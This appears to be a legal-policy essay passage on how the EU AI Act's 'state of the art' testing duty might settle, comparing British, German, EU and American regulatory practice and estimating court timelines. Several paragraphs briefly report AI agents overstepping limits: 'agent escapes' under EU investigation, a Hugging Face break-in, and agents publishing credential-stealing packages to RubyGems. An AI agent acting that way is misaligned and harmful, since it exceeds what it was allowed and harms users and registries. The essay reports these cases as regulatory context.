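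Courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. The multiples come from the Sizewell inquiry, where nuclear inspectors suggested in evidence about three for workers, and between two and ten for the public depending on the size of the risk. An employer may argue for a smaller multiple but must justify it.

Most employers never do this arithmetic. They follow what the HSE calls "good practice", meaning ways of controlling a risk that the HSE has judged to satisfy the law. Its guidance on legionnaires' disease, for example, is to store hot water at 60°C or more and have it reach the tap at 50°C within a minute, which a hotel manager can check with a thermometer. By contrast, the EU Code's "best practice" depends on what AI providers accept among themselves.

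Some British codes also have more legal force than the EU's. If prosecutors show that an employer departed from a relevant approved code of practice, the court will treat the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. The codes also protect employers by giving them certainty. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a knitting worker with damaged hearing sued over noise below the 90-decibel figure in an official 1972 code. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that an ordinary employer had been entitled to rely on that figure until the late 1980s. Scientists had known during that period that lower levels could harm some people, and some workers lost part of their hearing while the figure was out of date.

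The European Commission challenged the phrase "reasonably practicable", arguing that an EU directive made employers responsible for workers' safety without any such limit. In June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It found that the directive didn't require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause, as British courts applied it, fell short of the directive. By then there were nearly sixty years of case law on the phrase, so the judges were assessing a much more definite standard than the words alone provided.

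### The German ladder

German statutes use three expressions for how advanced a safety measure has to be. The least demanding is the "generally accepted rules of technology", common in building law. In 1910 the country's highest court explained that a rule of building counts as accepted when it is correct in theory and practitioners are generally convinced of it. Judges can therefore identify accepted rules by asking what most competent builders think.

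Published industry standards help show what a trade's accepted rules are, but they aren't decisive. In a 1998 dispute over sound insulation, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that standards from DIN, the national standards institute, are private recommendations that may match the accepted rules or lag behind them. A builder who follows an old DIN standard can therefore still lose in court if the accepted rules have since changed.

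The middle expression, "state of the art", appears in the law on industrial pollution. It refers to advanced methods that look suitable for practical use, whether or not most companies have adopted them. The strictest is the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 applies to nuclear plants. Under that standard, a plant must have every precaution that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers can't yet build them, the authorities must not license the plant.

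A farmer living near the German town of Kalkar challenged the first construction permit for a fast breeder there, a new kind of reactor that would run on plutonium. The court hearing his case doubted that such vague wording was constitutional. It thought parliament might have to decide for itself whether the country should have breeder reactors, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

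The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978. It held that Parliament had made the basic decision to allow nuclear power and could leave the safety details to the executive. The judges explained what officials have to do under each expression. If the law refers to accepted rules, officials only have to identify the majority view among practitioners, but the law then always lags behind new technology. If it refers to the "state of the art", they have to enter into engineers' disagreements and decide what is necessary and feasible. If it refers to the "state of science and technology", they have to deal with scientific controversies as well.

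The judges allowed the open wording mainly because they thought it protected people better. If parliament fixed a safety level in the statute, it would stay the same as knowledge of the dangers grew. An open standard rises with that knowledge, which the court called "dynamic" protection of fundamental rights. The judges also accepted that no standard could remove all risk, and that citizens have to live with dangers so remote that, by "practical reason", they are practically impossible.

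This is the strongest judicial defence of words like those in Article 55, but it depends on officials keeping the standard up to date. In nuclear law, the Nuclear Safety Standards Commission, founded in 1972, did much of that work. Its members represented manufacturers, plant operators, public authorities, expert bodies and other groups such as trade unions. It wrote a rule only where experience had led the experts towards a common view, and adopted it only if five-sixths of the members agreed. It issued around 90 standards, on subjects from earthquake protection to the testing of pipes.

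Later judges mostly left the science to the executive. In a 1985 case about a planned plant at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that judges should check whether the authorities had gathered enough information and avoided arbitrary assumptions, but should not replace the authorities' assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. The court also treated a government guideline on calculating radiation doses as binding on judges, within limits.

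German pollution law developed in a similar way. The federal government translates the "state of the art" into figures in a regulation called TA Luft. The 2002 edition, for example, generally limited dust to 20 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas. Courts normally apply these figures unless well-established advances in knowledge have made them outdated.

The Kalkar reactor never operated, despite the court victory. Its builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the state government withheld the final permits, and the federal government gave up on the project in 1991.

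### Best available techniques in European industry

EU law on industrial pollution has the most organised procedure of the four. Since 1996 it has required large installations, such as power stations, steelworks and chemical plants, to base their emissions on the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means that the technique is economically and technically viable for a company in that industry, even if nobody in its country uses it.

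A Commission office in Seville coordinates decisions about which techniques qualify. For each industry it convenes a group with members from national governments, companies and environmental organisations. The group agrees on what to measure and sends questionnaires to individual plants, which report their emissions, equipment and operating conditions. The office drafts a reference document, and the members debate it and settle the text at a final meeting. Governments then vote on the document's conclusions, and the Commission adopts them as law.

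Suppose six power stations report how much sulphur dioxide is in their exhaust gas, in milligrams per cubic metre. Four with modern scrubbers report 40, 70, 110 and 125, and two with older equipment report 210 and 320. If the group agrees that the older stations could afford modern scrubbers, it will name scrubbing as a best available technique and give something like 40 to 125 as the range a plant should achieve. Companies and environmental groups will argue about the same measurements, with companies trying to show that 125 reflects normal conditions and environmental groups pointing to 40.

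The conclusions for large combustion plants, adopted in 2017, set a range of 10 to 130 milligrams as a yearly average for existing large coal power stations. The general limit in EU legislation had been 200 milligrams.

At first these documents were only guidance. National authorities had to take them into account, but permits still varied widely between countries, and many fell short of what the documents described. In 2010 the EU therefore made their conclusions binding. An authority now has to set limits that keep a plant within the range, but it may grant an exception if local conditions or the plant's technical features would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit. Authorities have four years from the publication of the conclusions to update existing permits and make sure that plants comply. Many authorities had chosen the lenient end of the range until a 2024 revision of the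 law required them to set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve.

A review usually takes three to four years, and the Commission aims to review each industry at least every eight years. Disputed reviews take longer. The review for large combustion plants started in October 2011, and the Commission adopted its conclusions in July 2017. Existing plants had until August 2021 to comply, nearly ten years after the review started.

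Courts have dealt more with this system's procedures and exceptions than with its emission limits, and neither of the two rulings described here decided how much sulphur a power station may emit. Poland, which depended heavily on coal, challenged the 2017 conclusions, and in January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled them because the Commission had applied the wrong voting rule. The court left them in effect for up to a year so that governments could vote again, and the Commission readopted them that November. In 2023, in a case about a Bulgarian coal plant, the Court of Justice narrowed the exceptions by holding that an authority must refuse one that would contribute to a breach of air quality limits.

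### Few firms, secret data, fast change

In all four fields, judges left public bodies to work out the technical content of the standard. The judges themselves explained how to weigh costs, required warnings, struck down a vague order and corrected a vote. In each field, a public body published the technical content where every company could read it, in a complaint, a guidance note, a technical rule or a set of conclusions. Much of that content came from industry practice, but the practice became the standard only after officials had examined it.

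The AI Office has far fewer companies to learn from than regulators in these other fields. The EU's industrial emissions law covers about 50,000 installations, and the HSE deals with employers in almost every trade. If 5 to 15 providers have the heavier duties, the AI Office could examine all of them and still have fewer cases than the FTC brought in two years. With so few providers, one unusual company can distort any average, and data is hard to publish without revealing which company it came from.

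German nuclear power shows that a vague safety standard can gain a settled meaning even when it covers few reactors and operators. The country never had more than a few dozen reactors, and by the end four utilities ran nearly all of them. But no reactor could start without a permit, so officials had to decide each time whether it was safe enough. By contrast, a developer in the EU can release a model without the AI Office's approval, and the AI Office may never say whether the testing was adequate.

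Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The group in Seville can argue productively because its members see figures from the same plants, but AI developers see little of one another's test results. The 2024 revision of the emissions law lets officials and representatives of environmental groups see commercially sensitive data if they sign confidentiality agreements. A similar arrangement could work for the less dangerous parts of AI evaluations, though probably not for test questions about making a pathogen.

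A British-style calculation needs data that may not exist for AI. Engineers can estimate that a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding because they have decades of records on how often valves, pumps and alarms fail. Nobody has comparable records of AI models helping people to build weapons, so an AI developer could overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of 100 without knowing it. In the HSE's example, if the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the most that the company might have to spend would rise from £93,000 to £9.3 million.

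AI also changes quickly. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, a model that struggled to stay on topic for a page. Even the German approach, which the Constitutional Court praised for keeping up with knowledge, was slow in practice. The government took 19 years to replace the 2002 edition of TA Luft, and a standard for testing AI models would be useless long before it was that old.

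Of the four methods, the FTC's is probably the easiest to speed up. A complaint needs evidence about only one company, not an industry-wide survey or agreement among experts, and it can describe a new kind of failure as soon as investigators understand it. The Commission could get some of the same benefit by publishing a detailed account of each case it opens or closes, including what the developer did and why that was or wasn't enough.

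## Under what conditions does a standard settle?

A safety standard has settled once developers and officials expect the same conduct, treat it as required and stop reopening the question. The theories of practice and the older fields suggest eight conditions for this, some much better supported than others.

### Expecting the same conduct

People can't learn what to expect from a duty that officials rarely apply. Justice Frankfurter's opinion in the steel seizure case supports this, since he considered 252 land withdrawals enough to establish a practice, but not three seizures. The support is moderate, because German officials worked out a nuclear safety standard with only a few dozen reactors. A small number of cases may be enough if an official has to decide every one.

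The best-supported condition is that others can see the practice. The International Law Commission won't count confidential conduct until other states learn of it, and in all four older fields a public body published the technical content. But the AI Office does much of its work in private. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. Formal requests are no more visible. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about the summer's incidents on 24 November, but other developers can't read them.

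The subject also has to change more slowly than the practice forms, or people will agree on a test that no longer detects anything. Legal theorists pay little attention to this condition, perhaps because a constitutional question can stay the same for a century. Evidence from the older fields strongly supports it. British employers, for example, could rely on an official noise figure for years after scientists knew that lower levels could harm some workers.

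### Treating it as required

A developer that knows the regulator accepted a rival's four weeks of testing still needs to know why. If it was because the biology test takes four weeks to run, a developer with a faster test can finish sooner. Madison's idea of liquidation requires reasons, and the judges in *Wyndham* learned more from the FTC's complaints, which described failures, than from its settlement orders. Historical gloss can form without reasons, so the support for requiring them is good but not unanimous.

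For a standard to settle, the parties also have to interpret its words in similar ways, as Black's work on regulatory conversations suggests. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) describe how engineers and lawyers on the same project can read a duty differently. An engineer who has to "assess robustness" looks for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer thinks about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work. The support for this condition is moderate, because a shared interpretation is also partly a result of settlement. People come to read the words more similarly as they work through cases together.

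### Ending the argument

Silence is weak evidence that people accept a standard unless they had a real chance to object. This condition is stricter in the theories than in the cases, since the FTC built its minimum standard for data security from settlements that hardly anyone contested. But when LabMD did object, a court threw out the FTC's order against it.

In the EU, a provider can respond formally once proceedings are under way. But the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, let the Commission investigate and request measures before opening proceedings, so a good deal of practice can form before the provider has that chance. For outsiders, Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These help only people who know enough about a developer's conduct to complain.

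For a standard to settle, officials must stay consistent long enough for others to plan around them. The evidence for this is moderate and mostly indirect. For example, the FTC has used similar wording in its orders for over a decade.

Finally, some body has to be able to settle disputes over what the standard requires. Courts did this in Britain and Germany, but the American minimum settled with very few judgments, so such a body seems to matter most when a determined company refuses to accept the standard. The Commission is planning proceedings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and these could produce the first such dispute under Article 55.

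### Four standards compared

The table shows how far each standard met the conditions in early December 2026.

| Condition | EU duties on advanced models | California's SB 53 | American data security | British workplace safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough occasions | Partly met: few providers, but each new model needs a report | Partly met: few developers, and no court ruling on a framework | Met: dozens of cases over two decades | Met: hundreds of prosecutions a year |
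| Visible acts | Partly met: the Code is public, but reports on models mostly aren't | Partly met: frameworks are public, but investigations may not be | Met: the FTC publishes complaints and orders | Met: the regulator publishes guidance and codes |
| Reasons given | Partly met: developers record reasons, but the AI Office has issued no decision | Partly met: developers must justify changes, but officials have explained little | Partly met: complaints show what is inadequate, not what is enough | Met: a court explained the test and the regulator explained its figures |
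| Real chance to object | Partly met: providers can respond, but outsiders see too little | Partly met: developers can go to court, but only the state can enforce the law | Partly met: companies could fight, but most settled | Met: employers can show that they complied another way |
| Same reading | Partly met: signatories share a glossary but may disagree about tests before release | Unmet: each company writes its own text, and OpenAI's critics read its text differently | Partly met: people agree on the minimum only | Partly met: most follow the same guidance, but "gross disproportion" has no fixed size |
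| Slow-changing subject | Unmet: new models arrive every few months | Unmet: the same models | Partly met: attacks change, but weak passwords remain a problem | Met: most hazards change slowly |
| Consistent officials | Partly met: the AI Office has kept to similar themes, but only for months | Unmet: the law is too new to have a record | Met: similar orders for over a decade | Met: the same basic test since 1949 |
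| Body able to close | Partly met: the Court of Justice could rule, but has no case | Partly met: a ruling might cover only one company's text | Partly met: courts can rule, but few cases reach them | Met: courts have ruled repeatedly |

American data security is the most informative case. It acquired a settled minimum although companies rarely objected and courts rarely ruled, so a standard can apparently settle without meeting all the conditions if it has many published cases and a steady regulator. How far a company must go beyond the minimum did not settle, and reasons and rulings would have helped most with that question. British workplace safety has settled best, but it has had more than seventy years to do so. The fit between conditions and outcomes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the conditions come from these same cases.

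Officials could repair most of the EU's shortfalls by publishing more and explaining more. They can't make AI develop more slowly.

### Content and method

A duty to follow the "state of the art" is meant to become more demanding as knowledge improves, so permanent agreement on one test would defeat its purpose. The content of the standard is what a developer has to do now, such as run a particular test for hidden biological knowledge. The method for changing that content is separate, and covers who decides, by what criteria and how often.

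German pollution law has a settled method for defining the "state of the art", in which the government turns it into numerical limits, so officials can tighten the limit on dust without reopening the question of who sets it.

The AI Act's method for revising its computing threshold is incomplete because it has no timetable. Article 51(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, specifies who decides and by what criterion, but requires the Commission to act only "when necessary". Officials can therefore put off the decision, and by September 2026 they had done so for more than a year after the Code's drafters questioned the threshold.

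Even less is settled for the tests under Article 55, since neither the Act nor the Code specifies who identifies the state of the art or when expectations should change. The Future Society's memo would leave the final decision to the AI Office. By contrast, *Boiling the Frog*, a 2026 paper that introduces a safety benchmark for AI agents, argues for having the standards system identify the state of the art, and speeding that system up, rather than creating a permanent procedure for case-by-case rulings.

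Using standards has some appeal because a standard reaches every company at once, while a ruling addresses only one. But the same paper notes that nobody had requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. In the meantime, the AI Office has to judge the reports it receives.

One objection to this distinction is that settling the method may only move the vagueness elsewhere. Two developers can accept that the AI Office will judge whether a test is proportionate and still disagree about whether fifteen days is too long. Officials are working on the proportionality criterion. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced research by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden.

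Deciding how much risk to accept is harder. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework specifies "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Even if everyone agreed on how to choose the best biology test, they would still have to decide what score is low enough for a release.

A settled method is a realistic goal for AI because the method's parts can stay useful through many generations of models. The standard's content will probably settle only at a minimum that rules out plainly inadequate answers. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent shows what such a minimum could look like. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the recitals give examples of adequate safeguards, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The law firm infers that a provider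 relying only on its contract terms would struggle to show that it had done enough.

A list like this can last because it names types of safeguard without specifying a product or a score. A similar minimum under Article 55 could rule out releasing a frontier model that has only been tested with a written exam, though it wouldn't identify the best test available that month.

### How fast is each process?

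The processes that could settle what "state of the art" means take longer than the gap between OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, an average of about two and a half months apart. The pace had not slowed by late 2026.

| Process | Time | Releases in that time at OpenAI's pace |
|---|---|---|
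| Signatory updates its report on a leading model | Every 6 months | 2 or 3 |
| Signatory reassesses its safety framework | At least every 12 months | Up to 5 |
| AI Office reviews the Code | At least every 2 years | Up to 10 |
| EU reviews best available techniques for one industry | 3 to 4 years | 15 to 20 |
| Standards bodies write standards for high-risk AI | More than 3 years | More than 15 |

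Samwald and colleagues' safety chapter sets the timetables for signatories, with some exceptions. For example, a developer can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month. The two-year figure is from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for their work on high-risk AI in May 2023, and that delays in this work contributed to the postponement of July 2026.

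Frequent releases don't prevent settlement by themselves, since each one is another occasion to apply the standard. It matters more how long a test stays useful compared with how long officials take to endorse it. Let N be the number of developers, g the months between each developer's releases, T the months for which the test stays useful, and D the months officials need to examine it and publish their view. If T is greater than D, the number of releases that the endorsed test can govern is roughly:

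N × (T − D) / g

Suppose eight developers each release a model every three months, and a test stays useful for 18 months. If the AI Office endorses the test after six months, the endorsement covers the remaining 12 months, or 32 releases. If endorsement takes 15 months, it covers eight releases. A standards body that needs three years would endorse the test 18 months after it stopped being useful.

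The same three years would be tolerable for a rule about how to document a test or check an evaluator's independence, because such a rule might last ten years. So it makes sense for standards bodies to work on the method and for the AI Office to handle the content through guidance. That depends on the office working quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

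### The case for leaving the question open

Some uncertainty may be useful while people are still finding out what works. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, make this argument with a model adapted from the sociologist James Coleman. It divides the people who shape AI regulation into three levels:

- **Macro:** the Commission, which can change the detailed rules.
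- **Meso:** bodies in the middle, including the AI Office, national authorities and standards bodies. They turn the law into guidance for companies and pass what they learn back up.
- **Micro:** the companies and others who build and test AI, and who have to work out what the law means in practice.

Legal duties push developers to test their models, and the results can lead regulators to revise their guidance. For example, if the law requires state-of-the-art testing, three developers might respond differently. One might give its model a written exam, another might watch novices use the model in a laboratory, and the third might briefly retrain the model to reveal hidden knowledge. If the AI Office compared the results and found that the exam missed most of the danger, it could advise the Commission to change its guidance. If the office had made the exam compulsory at the start, the other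 two developers would have had less reason to try other methods.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues call this mistake "premature closure". They expect an overly specific rule to become outdated and need further rules to correct it, while companies follow a checklist instead of thinking about the risk. Early drafting also favours whoever can afford to send experts to the meetings. The concern is stronger for frontier AI because there is still little evidence about which precautions work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trend towards more standardised approaches but finds that evidence on how well risk management works in the real world "remains limited".

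Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still aim for legal certainty in the long term, and they say that the value of uncertainty doesn't excuse deliberately leaving duties underspecified. As a compromise, they propose a common core of requirements without detailed metrics and thresholds.

The article offers fairly thin evidence for the benefits of uncertainty. It is mostly conceptual and concentrates on regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops a product such as recruitment software under a national authority's supervision. It does cite a project in which more than fifty companies tried out draft requirements of the AI Act and suggested improvements. In another project, participants found vague rules on human oversight a problem but liked the freedom to bring in several points of view. These examples show that people can learn from an unclear duty when someone organises the work and records the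 results.

Learning is much less certain without that organisation. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of ten years of financial regulatory sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved the wider regulatory system. They recommend keeping negative results and reporting evidence in comparable forms, because otherwise each company learns only for itself.

The AI Office's private dialogues carry the same risk. Ten developers could each spend a month discovering that the same test doesn't work, and an eleventh would have no way of knowing. If the results stay secret, developers still face uncertainty, but most of the learning that is supposed to justify it never spreads.

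### What firms and the public lose by waiting

Companies need to know the standard before they commit money and set launch dates. Very wide uncertainty can also lead a developer to give up on compliance, as in the earlier model where spending fell to zero. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews "to increase predictability for providers", with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

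The public also benefits from predictability. If nobody knows what a duty requires, a developer that did very little can always argue that it did enough. Delay can also leave people without protection for a time. For example, people whose job applications go through AI recruitment software must now wait until December 2027 for the Act's main safeguards.

A fixed timetable would give both groups some certainty while still letting the standard change. Suppose the AI Office updated a register of state-of-the-art tests every January and July, and each new entry applied to models released at least three months later. A developer five weeks from launch would know which tests to run. But a better test confirmed in early February would not enter the register until July or apply until October, after about three more releases at OpenAI's pace. Eight months is too long to wait for a test that reveals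 a serious danger, so the timetable would need the chairs' emergency exception.

The office would also need a way to tell when a question is ready to close. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues suggest that software for sandboxes could help by recording each change to the agreed requirements and tests, so that people can see when the changes become minimal. The Code already gives the AI Office similar records, because signatories must attach a log of what changed and why to every update of their frameworks and model reports. If six of eight developers had kept the same biology test through three updates, after trying alternatives and explaining why they were worse, that test would be a good candidate for the register. If they had kept it only because nobody had looked for anything better, the office should leave the question open and ask them to look.

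## What fails when no court rules?

Suppose the AI Office puts a biology test on its register. Seven developers run the test, and an eighth refuses because it thinks Article 55 requires less. A court could decide who is right, but by 5 December 2026 no court had interpreted Article 55, and none is likely to do so before about 2030.

### What a judgment would add

Without a judgment, the developer can raise the same objection at every release. A judgment would prevent this, because neither the developer nor the AI Office could reopen the case once the time for appeals had passed.

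A judgment would also guide later cases, because the other seven developers could read the judges' reasons. If the AI Office and the eighth developer settle the matter in a private call instead, two companies with nearly identical models may face different requirements without knowing it.

Courts also check whether a regulator has stayed within its statute. In June 2026, the EU's General Court, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, partly annulled the Commission's designation of Meta as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

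Nobody has yet checked the Commission's reading of "serious incident" in this way. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the harms the Act lists. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* defends this addition because the reports are meant to keep the regulator informed about systemic risks. But it concedes that serious harm to property is the only listed harm that might fit the Hugging Face break-in, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the break-in would not count on a literal reading.

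In a less famous incident in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. If a court accepted the Commission's reading, OpenAI might have broken the law. Otherwise, the Commission would be asking for reports that the Act doesn't require.

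Finally, the prospect of a judgment affects cases that settle. Suppose a developer faces a €60 million fine, and both sides think there is a 70% chance that a court would uphold it. The developer expects to lose €42 million in court plus €3 million in legal costs, so it should accept any settlement that costs it less than €45 million. If the Commission has the same legal costs and values a euro of safety commitments as much as a euro of fines, it should accept anything above €39 million, so the two can settle between those amounts.

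With no earlier rulings to go on, the developer might put the probability at 40% and the Commission at 80%. The developer would then offer at most €27 million, and the Commission would want at least €45 million. This deadlock may eventually lead to the missing judgment, unless the Commission decides it can't spare the staff and drops the case.

### Why so few disputes reach a judge

A developer with a model to sell usually wants to end a dispute quickly, and the AI Act lets it offer binding commitments instead of contesting the case. The Commission can save years of work by accepting them. Signatories of the Code also have little reason to challenge its legal basis in court, since they rely on it themselves.

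Outsiders can rarely bring a case. They don't see the reports on models, and EU law generally lets people challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them "directly and individually". A safety group that thought the AI Office had accepted too little testing would probably not meet this requirement. Judges will therefore mostly hear claims that the AI Office demanded too much rather than too little.

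Guidance is also hard to challenge in court. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to hear Belgium's challenge to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because it was not binding. In 2021, after a French banking federation sued the French regulator for applying European guidelines, the Court held that a national judge could ask it whether those guidelines were valid. But that route requires a national authority that applies the guidance, and only the Commission enforces Article 55.

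Article 55 can still come before national courts in a private lawsuit, for example if a hacked company sues a developer, but only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. According to the Judicial Network of the European Union's *News@JNEU Issue 13* (2026), national courts whose decisions can't be appealed must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, with some exceptions. Lower courts can choose whether to refer them.

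### A telephone bill and a road accident

The district court in Sofia was the first to send the Court of Justice questions about the AI Act. In that case, C-806/24, a telecoms company is suing a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the customer objects to the automatic calculation of his fees and relies on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI.

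The Sofia judge sent 17 questions, which appear in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). One is whether a court may demand the source code behind a bill. Many of the others are about ordinary consumer law, such as how much a company may charge for ending a contract early, and none of the 17 mentions Article 55.

In July 2025, the same judge sent a second request in the dispute. The Court of Justice found it manifestly inadmissible that December because the request lacked sufficient information (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026)). The first request was still before the Court in May 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026).

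The other pending case is between two Bulgarian insurers. An expert witness used software that simulates a road accident, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), and the Sofia court wants to know whether this makes the software a high-risk AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* notes that the case also raises the wider question of whether judges may ask about parts of a regulation that don't apply yet. If so, courts could clarify duties before companies have to obey them. That would have helped with Article 55 in 2024, but its duties already apply.

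Smith thinks neither case can succeed on Article 86, at least for now. A separate case on Google's Gemini doesn't concern safety testing either. In that case, an adviser to the Court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

### When could a ruling on Article 55 come?

The most likely route to a court ruling starts with the proceedings the Commission was planning against OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate below uses the average durations for 2025 in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities* and the lengths of the two Commission cases that ended in fines under the Digital Services Act. The case against Temu took about 19 months and the case against X about 24.

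| Step | Time allowed | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens proceedings | | December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Commission adopts a decision | 19 to 24 months | July 2028 to January 2029 |
| Company files a challenge | Just over 2 months | September 2028 to March 2029 |
| General Court rules | 16 to 19 months | January to October 2030 |
| Court of Justice rules on an appeal | About 19 months, including time to file | August 2031 to May 2032 |

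If OpenAI kept releasing models at its 2025 pace, it would release about 15 more before the earlier of the two judgments.

The averages include trade mark and staff disputes, so a first case on AI safety could easily take longer. Meta waited about two and a half years for a judgment on its gatekeeper designation, but the General Court decided a similar challenge by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in eight months under a fast procedure. Parties appealed 26% of the General Court's decisions, and the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's decision in 24 of the 156 appeals it closed in 2025. A judgment from 2030 would therefore probably stand, but developers couldn't be certain of it for another year or two.

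The Court of Justice could answer sooner if a national court referred a question to it. It took an average of 16.7 months across all its cases, so a question that arrived in January 2027 might get an answer by mid-2028. But if OpenAI and Anthropic offer commitments that the Commission accepts, there may be no judgment.

### How the Court might treat the Code

When judges do rule on Article 55, they will have to decide how much weight to give a document that outside experts wrote. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock it had used under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin, because pyrite in the rock had swollen and cracked the building. The supplier's contract referred to a European standard for such rock, which a private standards body had drafted.

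The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law and that the Court could interpret it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Products that met the standard gained a presumption of conformity, but the Court held that this presumption didn't require the Irish judge to treat the rock as good enough under the contract. By the same logic, a developer that met a future harmonised standard for AI could still lose a private lawsuit.

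The Code has some of the features that mattered in *James Elliott*. The AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission and the board of member states found the Code adequate. But following it brings no presumption of conformity, and the Commission can no longer formally approve a code. The Court could still treat the Code as part of EU law, but that reading would be strained.

An older case, *Grimaldi* (1989), is a better guide. Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that he blamed on using pneumatic drills. Belgium's list of occupational diseases didn't include the condition, but Commission recommendations supported his claim. The Court held that recommendations create no rights by themselves, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially when they clarify national law or supplement binding EU rules.

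The Code supplements a binding rule in much the same way, although the Commission didn't write it. The Court would probably consult the Code's definition of "state of the art" as informed evidence, but depart from it if the Act's wording or purpose supported a different meaning. The eighth developer could then argue that the biology test goes beyond Article 55, but it would have to explain why the experts were wrong.

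A further problem is that secret tests may not bind the public. In 2022 the Court considered a law that required cigarette emissions to be measured using standards from ISO, an international standards body. The EU had not published those standards. The Court held that they could bind tobacco companies, which had access to them, but not the general public. A biology test that the AI Office shared only with developers might bind them on similar grounds. But a person harmed by a model that had passed could argue that the secret test did not defeat their claim.

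### The World Trade Organization without its appeal judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the nearest thing to an experiment because it lost its highest judges while the rest of its system kept running. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel decides the case first. Until December 2019, the loser could then appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven members. That body has been unable to hear appeals since then because the United States blocked new appointments.

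A panel's ruling doesn't bind the loser while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". In September 2026 the WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, four in the past year (Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026)). The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) had already listed pending appeals in 25 disputes at the end of 2022, so the director was probably leaving out appeals from before the breakdown.

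In January 2026, for example, a panel ruled that American tax credits favouring domestic products broke WTO rules (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026). On 24 February the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and appealed to that same body (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By November it had blocked them 102 times. It argued that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and said it had identified 56 examples of this (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

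Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system isn't functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases between the paralysis and October 2026. That is about eight a year, compared with roughly 24 a year from 1995 to 2019. So governments still find panels useful, but they use them much less. The pandemic and the tariff wars may explain some of the decline.

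For *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, Howse read all the panel rulings issued between the breakdown and mid-2023 and found that panels still followed the Appellate Body's earlier decisions, with only small changes. Governments didn't ask them to do otherwise. This is ironic, because one American complaint had been that the Appellate Body treated its own reports as precedent.

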